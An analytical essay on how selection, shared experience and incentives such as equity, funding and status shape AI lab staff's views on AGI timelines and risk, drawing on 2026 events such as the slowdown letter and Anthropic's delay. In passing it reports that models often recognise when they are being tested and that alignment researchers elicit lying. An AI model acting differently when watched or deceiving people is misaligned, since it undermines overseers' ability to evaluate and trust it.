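Companies in every industry tend to develop a common outlook, even when nobody plans it. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how this happens as managers screen employees, employees choose where to work, and people learn from shared experience.

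The model starts from the idea that people can honestly disagree about what will work. A manager wants employees who will make good decisions, and by her own lights those are the employees who agree with her. In a simplified version, an employee must choose between two research directions. The right choice is worth V to the company and the wrong one nothing. The manager believes with probability p that the first direction is right. To her, an employee who shares her view is worth p × V, and one who favours the other direction is worth (1 − p) × V. The difference is what agreement is worth to her:

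**value of agreement = (2p − 1) × V**

If a manager is 90% sure she is right and an employee's decision is worth $1 million, the employee's agreement with her is worth $800,000. If she is only 60% sure, it is worth $200,000. For a junior employee whose decisions are worth $10,000, agreement is worth at most $10,000 however sure the manager is, so she has little reason to screen for it. The manager can screen for agreement without wanting flattery or conformity. Candidates can also choose companies that share their views without wanting either, since a researcher who believes in scaling expects to achieve more at a company that is scaling and so applies there.

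Employees' beliefs would converge even if the manager hired at random, because everyone watches the same projects. Suppose one employee thinks scaling has a 30% chance of leading to AGI, and another thinks it has a 70% chance. Both see three models succeed, and consider each success twice as likely if scaling leads to AGI as if it doesn't. The first employee's probability rises to 77% and the second's to 95%, narrowing the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 18.

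The manager also chooses what everyone learns about. If a lab puts nearly all its computation into scaling, its staff learn a lot about scaling and very little about the methods they didn't try. They may have good grounds for believing that scaling works, but they have much weaker grounds for believing that nothing else would have worked as well.

Van den Steen found that shared beliefs should be stronger among a firm's more important employees, in firms whose managers have strong beliefs, and in older and more successful firms. These beliefs can also survive turnover, because firms use the same process to replace people who leave. He warned that when strong culture and good performance occur together, the success may have produced the culture. A successful lab's unity is therefore weak evidence that its shared beliefs made it succeed.

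### From dozens of staff to thousands

OpenAI had 50 employees when it wrote its charter, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026). Founders can interview everyone they hire at a company of 50, but not at one of 5,000, Anthropic's present size. In Van den Steen's model, growth should weaken screening for most new jobs, because each new employee's decisions matter less to the company. Meanwhile, the lab's successes give everyone more shared experience. So in a large lab, the founders' selection should matter most among senior researchers, and shared experience should explain more of what everyone else believes.

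As a lab grows, its early recruits soon have little effect on the average view of its staff. Suppose that 90% of a lab's first 200 employees expected AGI soon when they joined, and 50% of the next 4,800 did. About 52% of all 5,000 would have joined with that belief.

The founders' original network can't explain why 91% of Anthropic's staff expected Nobel-level AI by 2030. Even if all of the first 200 employees had stayed and answered the poll, they would have made up only 15% of respondents. Most of the others must have arrived with the belief or acquired it at Anthropic. Many joined after ChatGPT had made short timelines far more common, so the company may have hired many people who already held the belief without seeking them out.

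Selection for shared belief seems to have weakened. When TIME profiled Legg in 2023, about 600 people, or a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to an internal community he had started for people interested in AGI. Some of the others surely expected AGI soon but hadn't joined, but DeepMind was clearly no longer a company of AGI enthusiasts. Amodei's worry that people now join Anthropic for the wrong reasons suggests he thinks its mission filters out fewer people than it used to.

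OpenAI's public principles have also changed. The version Altman published in April 2026 mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the 2018 charter. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes the new position on competing with other labs as a complete reversal. The 2018 charter, which researchers who joined that year had read, promised that OpenAI would stand aside for a safer rival. Researchers who join now may never have heard of that promise. The new wording may affect applicants' risk estimates more than their timelines, because people who want to build AGI already know that OpenAI is trying to.

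Staff at a large lab can also keep repeating its founders' views after they have stopped believing them. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, modelled how shared beliefs give rise to social norms, and why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs. In their model, a firm's norms can drift from its members' beliefs, and such norms are more likely in attractive organisations. The frontier labs are attractive employers, so some staff who talk as though AGI is close may only be following a norm, and a new recruit could easily mistake this for sincere belief.

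### Experiments before the companies existed

Anthropic's founders already expected short timelines when they started the company, but they had acquired much of their confidence at OpenAI, by training models and measuring the results. A survey on their first day would have recorded their beliefs as a difference at entry, even though exposure in an earlier job had produced part of that difference. Selection still explains why these people ended up at Anthropic.

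Amodei and Sutskever both had formative experiences of scaling before they joined OpenAI, and neither was at a company devoted to AGI at the time. Amodei has said that he first noticed the effect of scale while working on speech recognition at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, in 2014 and 2015. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto.

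Thousands of other researchers read about AlexNet and watched speech recognition improve, and most did not conclude that AGI was near. Perhaps the people who ran the experiments learned something that readers of the papers missed. Or perhaps they were already inclined to think that a trend would continue, which drew them to the experiments. Anthropic's founders acknowledged a version of this problem in 2023, when they wrote that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development."

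Legg's timeline is the clearest case of belief coming first, since he took it from a book and public trends. OpenAI's founders feared AI first and formed their views about computation later, from their own projects. Anthropic's founders had seen the most evidence before they started their company, but it was mainly about how fast AI would improve. The example of a boat going in circles gave them much weaker grounds for expecting a catastrophe.

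## Incentives: how money, funding and status could shape views

Anthropic's founders had views on AI before they owned any of the company, so their shares can't have created those views. But rewards can sustain a belief, slowly change it, or discourage people from expressing it.

### Insincerity, self-persuasion and silence

An engineer at a frontier lab might think AGI is 20 years away while her employer's investors hope for five. She could be insincere, telling the investors five years while still believing 20. She could persuade herself, reading every encouraging result closely and excusing each failure until, after two years, she sincerely believes it will take five. Psychologists have produced this kind of self-persuasion in experiments outside AI. Or she could stay silent, leaving her colleagues to assume she agrees with them.

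An anonymous survey should reveal what an engineer believes if she is insincere in public, but it would miss self-persuasion, because a self-persuaded engineer would give the same answer whoever was asking. Their shares might also distinguish the two, since an insincere engineer would sell hers as soon as she could and a self-persuaded one would keep them. Economists have used this contrast to study bankers. People who stay silent in public do little harm to a survey if they reply to it, but their silence distorts what journalists, politicians and new recruits hear.

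Owning shares gives a lab's leaders a much stronger reason to misrepresent their views than it gives staff. If an engineer owns $2 million of shares and her interview raises the price by a thousandth of a percent, she gains $20. A chief executive who owns $10 billion of shares and raises the price by 1% gains $100 million. The engineer's private opinion doesn't affect the price. If her shares influence what she thinks, it is probably because she wants to be rich and wants her work to matter, and both wishes make it easier to talk herself into a convenient view.

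Job interviews can reward ordinary staff for being insincere, though. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked Amodei's habit of asking recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, but worried that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit will name a responsible practice whether or not it mattered to them. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

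### What each group's rewards predict

A lab's shares are worth more if powerful AI arrives soon. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit of $100 billion is worth about $62 billion today if it comes in five years and $15 billion if it comes in 20. Researchers who hold shares therefore have a financial incentive to favour short timelines. They also seem to have an incentive to favour low risk estimates, since a government that thought a product might kill everyone would probably restrict its sale.

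Safety funding most favours the view that the danger is serious and that more research would reduce it. A researcher at a safety non-profit who concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% has weakened the case for funding her job. If she concludes that it is 99% whatever anyone does, she also has little reason to ask for a research grant.

Academic rewards are harder to summarise. Journals favour novel work, which could encourage bold claims about AI, but they also publish papers that expose the limits of a popular model. Reviewers value caution, and colleagues may avoid someone whose claims they find eccentric. Shane Legg noted in 2009 that AGI researchers used to leave AGI out of their papers for this reason. On balance, these rewards probably encourage professors to predict long timelines and say little about extinction, while leaving them free to criticise companies over bias or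 privacy.

| Group | Main rewards | Predicted timeline | Fit with the evidence | Predicted risk estimate | Fit with the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab leaders | Equity, investment, influence over rules | Short | Good | Low, unless talk of danger attracts investors or hinders rivals | Poor for the simple prediction, since many leaders warn of catastrophe |
| Capabilities staff | Equity, pay, pride in the product | Short | Good at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere | Low | Unknown |
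| Safety staff at labs | Equity, and standing for finding dangers | Short | Good at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere | Low from equity, high from standing | Unclear, since the two rewards conflict |
| Safety researchers outside labs | Grants and standing that depend on serious danger | Short, because urgency attracts funds | Fair: more of them think existing methods can produce AGI | High | Good |
| Academics in other fields | Publications, grants, respect from colleagues | Long | Fair, though no survey compares them directly with lab staff | Low for extinction, higher for present harms | Fair on average, poor for some famous professors |

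The limited evidence fits the timeline column but doesn't show a general gap between industry and academia. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between people in the AI industry and other experts. A defender of the equity explanation can reasonably reply that most people in the industry own no shares in a frontier lab, but the explanation then applies only to the few companies whose value depends on AGI.

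If equity were the main influence on views about AI risk, company insiders who own shares should be the least worried, yet many of them sound alarmed. Money could explain their worry only if fear of AI were also profitable. In academia, Yoshua Bengio and Olle Häggström warn loudly about extinction, although their university posts do not obviously reward it. Academics' distrust of companies fits their incentives better, since companies hire away their younger colleagues at salaries that universities cannot match.

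### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known statement of the incentive explanation is *The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It opens with an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, supposedly because sharing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

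Taylor argued that the need for funding encourages people to predict that AI will arrive soon. A project leader who asks for a large grant has to claim that the project is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, which won €1.3 billion from the European Union after its founder predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away.

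Fear of a rival can also attract funding. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. American companies and the Defense Department responded with their own programmes. The Japanese project missed most of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government money. Taylor saw a similarity to the argument that a responsible group must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

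Taylor also thought that the field punished its critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked early AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me." When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, prominent researchers complained that he offered no alternative. Taylor reasoned that if critics may speak only once they have their own plans for building AGI, the public will hear only from people with such plans.

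She thought the usual problem was "covert deception hidden from conscious attention", such as motivated reasoning, and did not accuse most people of lying. She also allowed that some researchers might have real private evidence. Her argument is mostly about self-persuasion and silence, and the word "scam" in her title suggests an insincerity that she did not try to prove.

The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in the comments, along with two others. He said most of the people he knew who promoted short timelines worked at non-profits, so the motives of technology companies could not explain their views. He also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, and pointed out that evidence a person could find whether or not a theory is true should not change anyone's mind about it.

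A reader replied to Alexander that non-profits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because "they are more valuable when people seek their advice." This answers the point about non-profits, but it concerns danger rather than timelines. On the other point, Taylor herself said she could not have written an equally good essay about the opposite bias without lying.

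Another commenter wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers and that short ones had a reputation for hype. According to the commenter, researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, feared another collapse and saw long timelines as more respectable. The commenter listed well-known researchers who had said that AGI was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor whom Taylor had quoted as a critic of Marcus, wrote in to say that he was more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was.

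In 2019, status in the field as a whole probably favoured long timelines, while financial incentives at some companies and institutes favoured short ones. Taylor showed that the financial pressure existed, but not that it was stronger than the pressure from status. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better test than collecting examples.

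Six years later, a commenter who had shared some of Taylor's doubts returned to the discussion and admitted having badly underestimated AI's practical impact. The commenter said that those who had promoted AI in 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right that most people underrated it. An incentive to believe something is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not make the belief false.

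### Fear as advertising, and rules as a barrier

One explanation that critics of the labs give for why people with shares in AI companies would call AI dangerous is that the warnings make the technology seem powerful. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blogger joked that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". He wrote this in September 2026. In the preceding few days, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, had agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Amodei had then published an essay calling for a slowdown.

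Advertising could explain Amodei's essay, but it is an odd explanation for Coxon, who gave up his job. Using fear to advertise is also risky. A lab that wants to look powerful can publish benchmark results or mathematical proofs, which impress investors without giving lawmakers a reason to ban anything.

The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this charge against Amodei's proposals for legislation in November. He wrote in a post that the costs of compliance are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

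The arithmetic behind this is sound. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but more than a start-up with revenue of $20 million could pay. The argument may apply less to Amodei's plan, because the risk assessments he proposed would cover companies that train or deploy new frontier models, and few start-ups do that. Sacks has interests too, since a venture capitalist gains when start-ups face fewer rules.

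Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from liability. A company protecting itself would normally ask for a national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei's position on liability may partly be a response to Sacks, who had complained in September that the labs wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

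A more careful version of the charge allows that everyone is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei means what he says, but describes his September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic." For example, Amodei wanted every lab to adopt kinds of testing that Anthropic already did. An honest person can easily come to believe that his company already follows the best rules. He may also be right, since a company that cares about safety would presumably adopt the practices it thinks best.

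Karpf extends the argument to outside evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators with similar skills who sit in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to work there, and might go easy on a future employer. This slightly weakens the evidence from METR's visit to Anthropic, because METR's staff could hope for jobs there even though METR took no payment from the company. That hope does not clearly explain their main finding, though. Their estimate that progress had doubled may have flattered Anthropic's researchers, but they also criticised the company's risk report for understating the change.

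### What lab leaders did in 2026

Calls for a slowdown look like the clearest case of companies arguing against their own interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei set out his ideas for legislation, and Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

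A slowdown that everyone joins may cost the leading companies very little. A lab that stops alone for three months loses customers to the others, but if they all stop, each keeps its place and can go on selling its existing models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a point in its favour, but it also makes a company's support for a joint slowdown weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

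Sacks made the same point more rudely. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sacks told the companies the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." Five days later, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

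The lawsuit is only an allegation, and it is consistent with the leaders having spoken either from self-interest or sincerely. If the companies would profit from a joint slowdown, the subscribers have identified a motive. Leaders who were sincere accepted a legal risk by speaking, and may have lost political goodwill as well. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, though their warnings about danger may not be the only reason.

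What a company does alone is better evidence. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that some launches slipped. It was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival did not seem to be waiting.

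Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the delay. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that a company worried about its own model must have a very good one. If Amodei expected this reaction, the delay was not a sacrifice. But investors may also have been reacting to other news. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in attacking encryption, and the company disclosed on Monday that unreleased models had found a new, though impractical, attack. We can't tell from one morning's price how much each piece of news mattered, or what Amodei expected when he made the decision.

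Anthropic's stock market listing is easier to read as self-interest. The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Two months earlier, Karpf had written of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic delayed its next model 11 days after the listing.

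*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, and more forcefully if it is in the lead. Amodei also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so at some times and not at others. If Amodei is right about leadership, raising $81 billion helps with safety. But his theory implies that the most profitable strategy is often also the safest, and people should be especially careful with a belief that lets them have both profit and safety. Amodei acknowledged the tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field.

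All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in October. The pledge goes further against their interests, because a founder with $10 billion of shares would keep $2 billion and would personally gain only a fifth as much from a rise in the share price as they would otherwise. That makes simple greed a weaker explanation of what the founders say.

The founders' pledge to donate shares does not remove their interest in a high share price, because someone who plans to give shares to good causes still wants them to be worth a lot. The founders can donate without losing voting control of the company, and they give up nothing until they transfer the shares.

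### Employees who paid a price

Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice by an insider. He worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

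Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

OpenAI changed its policy within days of Piper's report. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

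His refusal is strong evidence against insincerity, because he expected to lose money by keeping the freedom to say what he thought. It is weaker evidence against self-persuasion, since people can make sacrifices for beliefs that their friends and colleagues helped them form. He also published detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so shares in the company cannot explain his short timeline.

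The exit agreement is also the best-documented example of an incentive to stay silent. Until May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former OpenAI employee who didn't criticize the company was content or was protecting a million dollars. People who thought the company too careless had the most criticism to withhold, so the agreement probably made former staff look less worried about risk than they were. But former employees who thought OpenAI exaggerated its progress would also have had to keep quiet, so the agreement could have hidden doubts about short timelines too.

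Current employees now seem able to say a good deal about AI risk. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They signed more than six weeks before Amodei's first essay, so they were not simply repeating his public statements. But signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than speaking alone, and the letter asked for the means to slow down rather than for an employer to stop. Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% is more striking, because he made it in his own name shortly before his company sold shares to the public. It suggests that Anthropic tolerates such statements from senior safety staff, but it is harder to know whether the company would tolerate them from a junior engineer on a product team.

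### When the explanation fits everything

Incentives can seem to explain whatever an AI company insider does. If she says that AI is safe, her view can be explained as protecting sales. If she says that it is dangerous, she can be accused of advertising its power or trying to burden smaller rivals. Her silence can be attributed to fear for her shares, and her resignation in protest to a desire for attention. Similarly, a professor who dismisses AGI can be accused of defending his specialism, and one who fears it can be accused of wanting to get on television.

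An explanation that fits every outcome gets no support from any of them. In terms of probability, an observer who is unsure whether self-interest or sincere concern lies behind someone's behaviour should revise the odds like this:

**new odds of self-interest = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if self-interested ÷ probability of the behaviour if sincere)**

Acts that risk a large personal loss deserve more weight as evidence of sincerity, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks a lab's chief executive is equally likely to be self-interested or sincere, and that a self-interested one would call for a joint slowdown with probability 60% and a sincere one with probability 80%. After the call, the probability of self-interest falls only from 50% to 43%. Now suppose the observer starts with the same odds for an employee, and thinks a self-interested one would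 risk most of her wealth to speak freely with probability 5% and a sincere one with probability 30%. If she does, the probability of self-interest falls from 50% to 14%. Most of what lab leaders did in 2026 is more like calling for a joint slowdown than risking most of one's wealth.

Karpf observed that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who think he is "the good AI guy" see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster see another sales pitch. If both groups come away more confident, at least one of them is treating its existing opinion of him as new evidence.

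Narrower claims about incentives are more useful because evidence can show them to be false. The public warnings from Anthropic's leaders count against the claim that equity makes people play down danger, though that claim may still hold for staff whom nobody has surveyed. Amodei's November proposals count against the claim that the labs want regulation to escape liability. The claim that OpenAI's exit agreement kept former staff quiet is well supported, since the company wrote the penalty into its own documents.

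## Safety and capabilities staff inside the same company

Researchers at a frontier lab differ from those at a university in almost every way, including their employer, pay, colleagues and the models they can use. Safety and capabilities staff within OpenAI or Anthropic differ much less, since they own shares in the same company, use much the same models and hear the same rumours about competitors. Anything that affects both groups equally can't explain why they disagree. So if safety staff have higher risk estimates, the cause is probably what they believed when they joined, the evidence they see in their job, or what earns respect on their team.

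### An imperfect match

Safety and capabilities staff learn different things about the same models. A pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and mostly sees whether the model is getting better. An alignment researcher may spend a year trying to make the model lie, and will collect many examples of it doing so.

Teams don't always share what they find. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024, according to a September 2026 Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

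Employees of the same company can also hold shares worth very different amounts. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 may own many times as much as someone who joined in 2025. If one team hired earlier than the other, comparing the two partly means comparing richer employees with poorer ones.

The two groups also overlap. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

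### Factions and departures at OpenAI

Karen Hao reported that Sam Altman described separate research, safety and startup groups within OpenAI in its early years. According to Tech Policy Press, she and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for their 2023 article on the attempt to remove Altman. Warwick, reviewing Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes only two "clans", one that tests models for threatening behaviour and one that rushes to sell them.

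Dividing staff into two clans, safety and capabilities, overlooks people who want to build AGI but have little interest in selling it. Like product engineers, they count as capabilities staff, but their views on risk may be closer to the safety team's. If so, the size of any gap between safety and capabilities staff depends on how many of the capabilities staff are product engineers.

Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, often with backgrounds in products, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or safety communities. Hiring like this can widen the gap in views between safety staff and everyone else even if nobody changes their mind.

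In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company. Leike said that OpenAI had given the team too few resources and too little say over its work, and that disagreements about this had reached a "breaking point", as Palazzolo reported in The Information. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. After Leike left, OpenAI's research division absorbed the team.

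Several other safety staff left OpenAI in the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and others told Vox something similar. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Vox's report, departing employees described a culture that put product speed ahead of safety. But not everyone left in protest. Sutskever said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI.

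These reasons concern trust and resources more than risk estimates. Two safety researchers could both put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and one might resign because she thinks managers ignore her while the other stays because she thinks they listen. Complaints about resources can also be partly about status. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises Keach Hagey's account of the earlier split between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders. Hagey describes personal slights and a constant feeling of being overlooked, as well as sincere worry about safety.

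When many people leave a team, its average view can change a lot. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Suppose, using invented estimates, that the 14 who left put the risk at 40% on average and the 16 who stayed put it at 15%. The team's average would have fallen from about 27% to 15%. If capabilities staff averaged 10% throughout, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from about 17 points to 5, although nobody had changed their mind. In a 2025 survey, the two groups would have seemed to be coming to agree.

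Some of the worried staff who left joined another AI company. Jan Leike, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, which presumably raised the average risk estimate among safety staff there.

### A resignation from the pretraining team

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was not on a safety team. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023.

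According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but expected a race to lead companies to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

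Some of what worried him is the kind of evidence that safety researchers usually report. He said that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." If pretraining staff see this behaviour every day, safety and capabilities staff share more evidence than their job titles suggest. But he hasn't said publicly what he thought before he joined OpenAI, so his case doesn't show how much the work changed his mind.

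Coxon also compared the two companies, saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People at the two companies do similar work on similar models, so if he is right, how much they worry depends on their employer as well as their job, through whom the company hires or what its culture encourages. But this is one person's impression, and he had been at Anthropic only briefly.

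Nolan described support from two current employees, both safety staff. They were Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within a decade. Nolan pointed out that the typical machine learning researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey had given 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. The public numbers alone don't show a huge gap, but Hubinger's was a minimum and covered only ten years, so his actual estimate may be much higher than the typical researcher's.

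Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that's true, it counts against the idea that equity makes people play down danger, since senior employees usually own the most. The pattern could come from exposure, because senior staff see more of the company's internal evidence, or from selection, because many of Anthropic's senior people joined when it recruited mainly from the AI safety community. Separating these explanations would require comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year. Marks gave no figures, and he may know the views of senior safety staff better than those of senior engineers on product teams.

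### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of insiders signed the July letter. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

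The version of *Pacing the Frontier* with 1,171 signatures includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, also signed. Many of these people are responsible for making models more capable, so support for the letter extended beyond safety teams. The count had risen to 1,324 when the programmer Willison wrote about the letter in early August.

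A 28 July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That is roughly 11% of Anthropic's staff and 7% of OpenAI's, assuming the companies had about 5,000 and 4,500 employees. The same calculation would mean little for Google and Meta, because most of their employees do not work on frontier models.

The list gives much less information about roles. Of the 867 people who gave their names, about 30 had "safety" or "alignment" in their titles, and about 17 had titles that named a stage of training, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Most of the others gave no title or a vague one. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, appears as "Member of Technical Staff", and so does Joe Carlsmith, who had written about scheming AI for years before he joined. Coxon's entry gives only his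 employer. The signatories also include recruiters, account executives and a content producer, who are neither safety nor capabilities staff.

Seventy people left public comments, and some of these show what each job contributes to people's concerns. Joseph, whose worry starts from how fast the models improve, wrote that they were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments, and that this had significantly increased the rate of progress. He wasn't sure where it would stop, and thought it prudent to be able to slow down. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was worried about how hard it is to keep the models safe. He described safety teams rushing to prevent new risks every few months, and expected them to run into problems that needed more time.

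Not every comment fits that pattern. David Clyde, a pretraining researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, a stronger statement than many safety researchers made. By contrast, Jeremy Hadfield, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, thought the current pace was not yet dangerous. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow down only as part of an enforceable international agreement.

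### Why the signatories are not a sample

An open letter lists only people who heard about it and decided to sign, whereas a poll of a company's staff chooses people at random and also records those who answer "no". The 89% of Anthropic's employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been on holiday, disliked the wording or worried about their careers.

The companies also influenced who signed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who agreed with the letter therefore had little to fear from signing, and an employee with doubts might have signed because her managers had. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards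 and Encode AI, also supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Employees who already knew people at such organisations may have heard about it sooner.

A signature on a letter can reveal little about what the signer believes, as an earlier case at OpenAI showed. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* recounts that 90% of employees had signed by that afternoon, including Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman days before. People may have signed because they admired Altman, feared for their shares or did not want to be the colleague who refused.

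Signatories can be sincere and still disagree about the danger, and The Decoder noted that they did disagree with one another. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1% can still support having the option to slow down.

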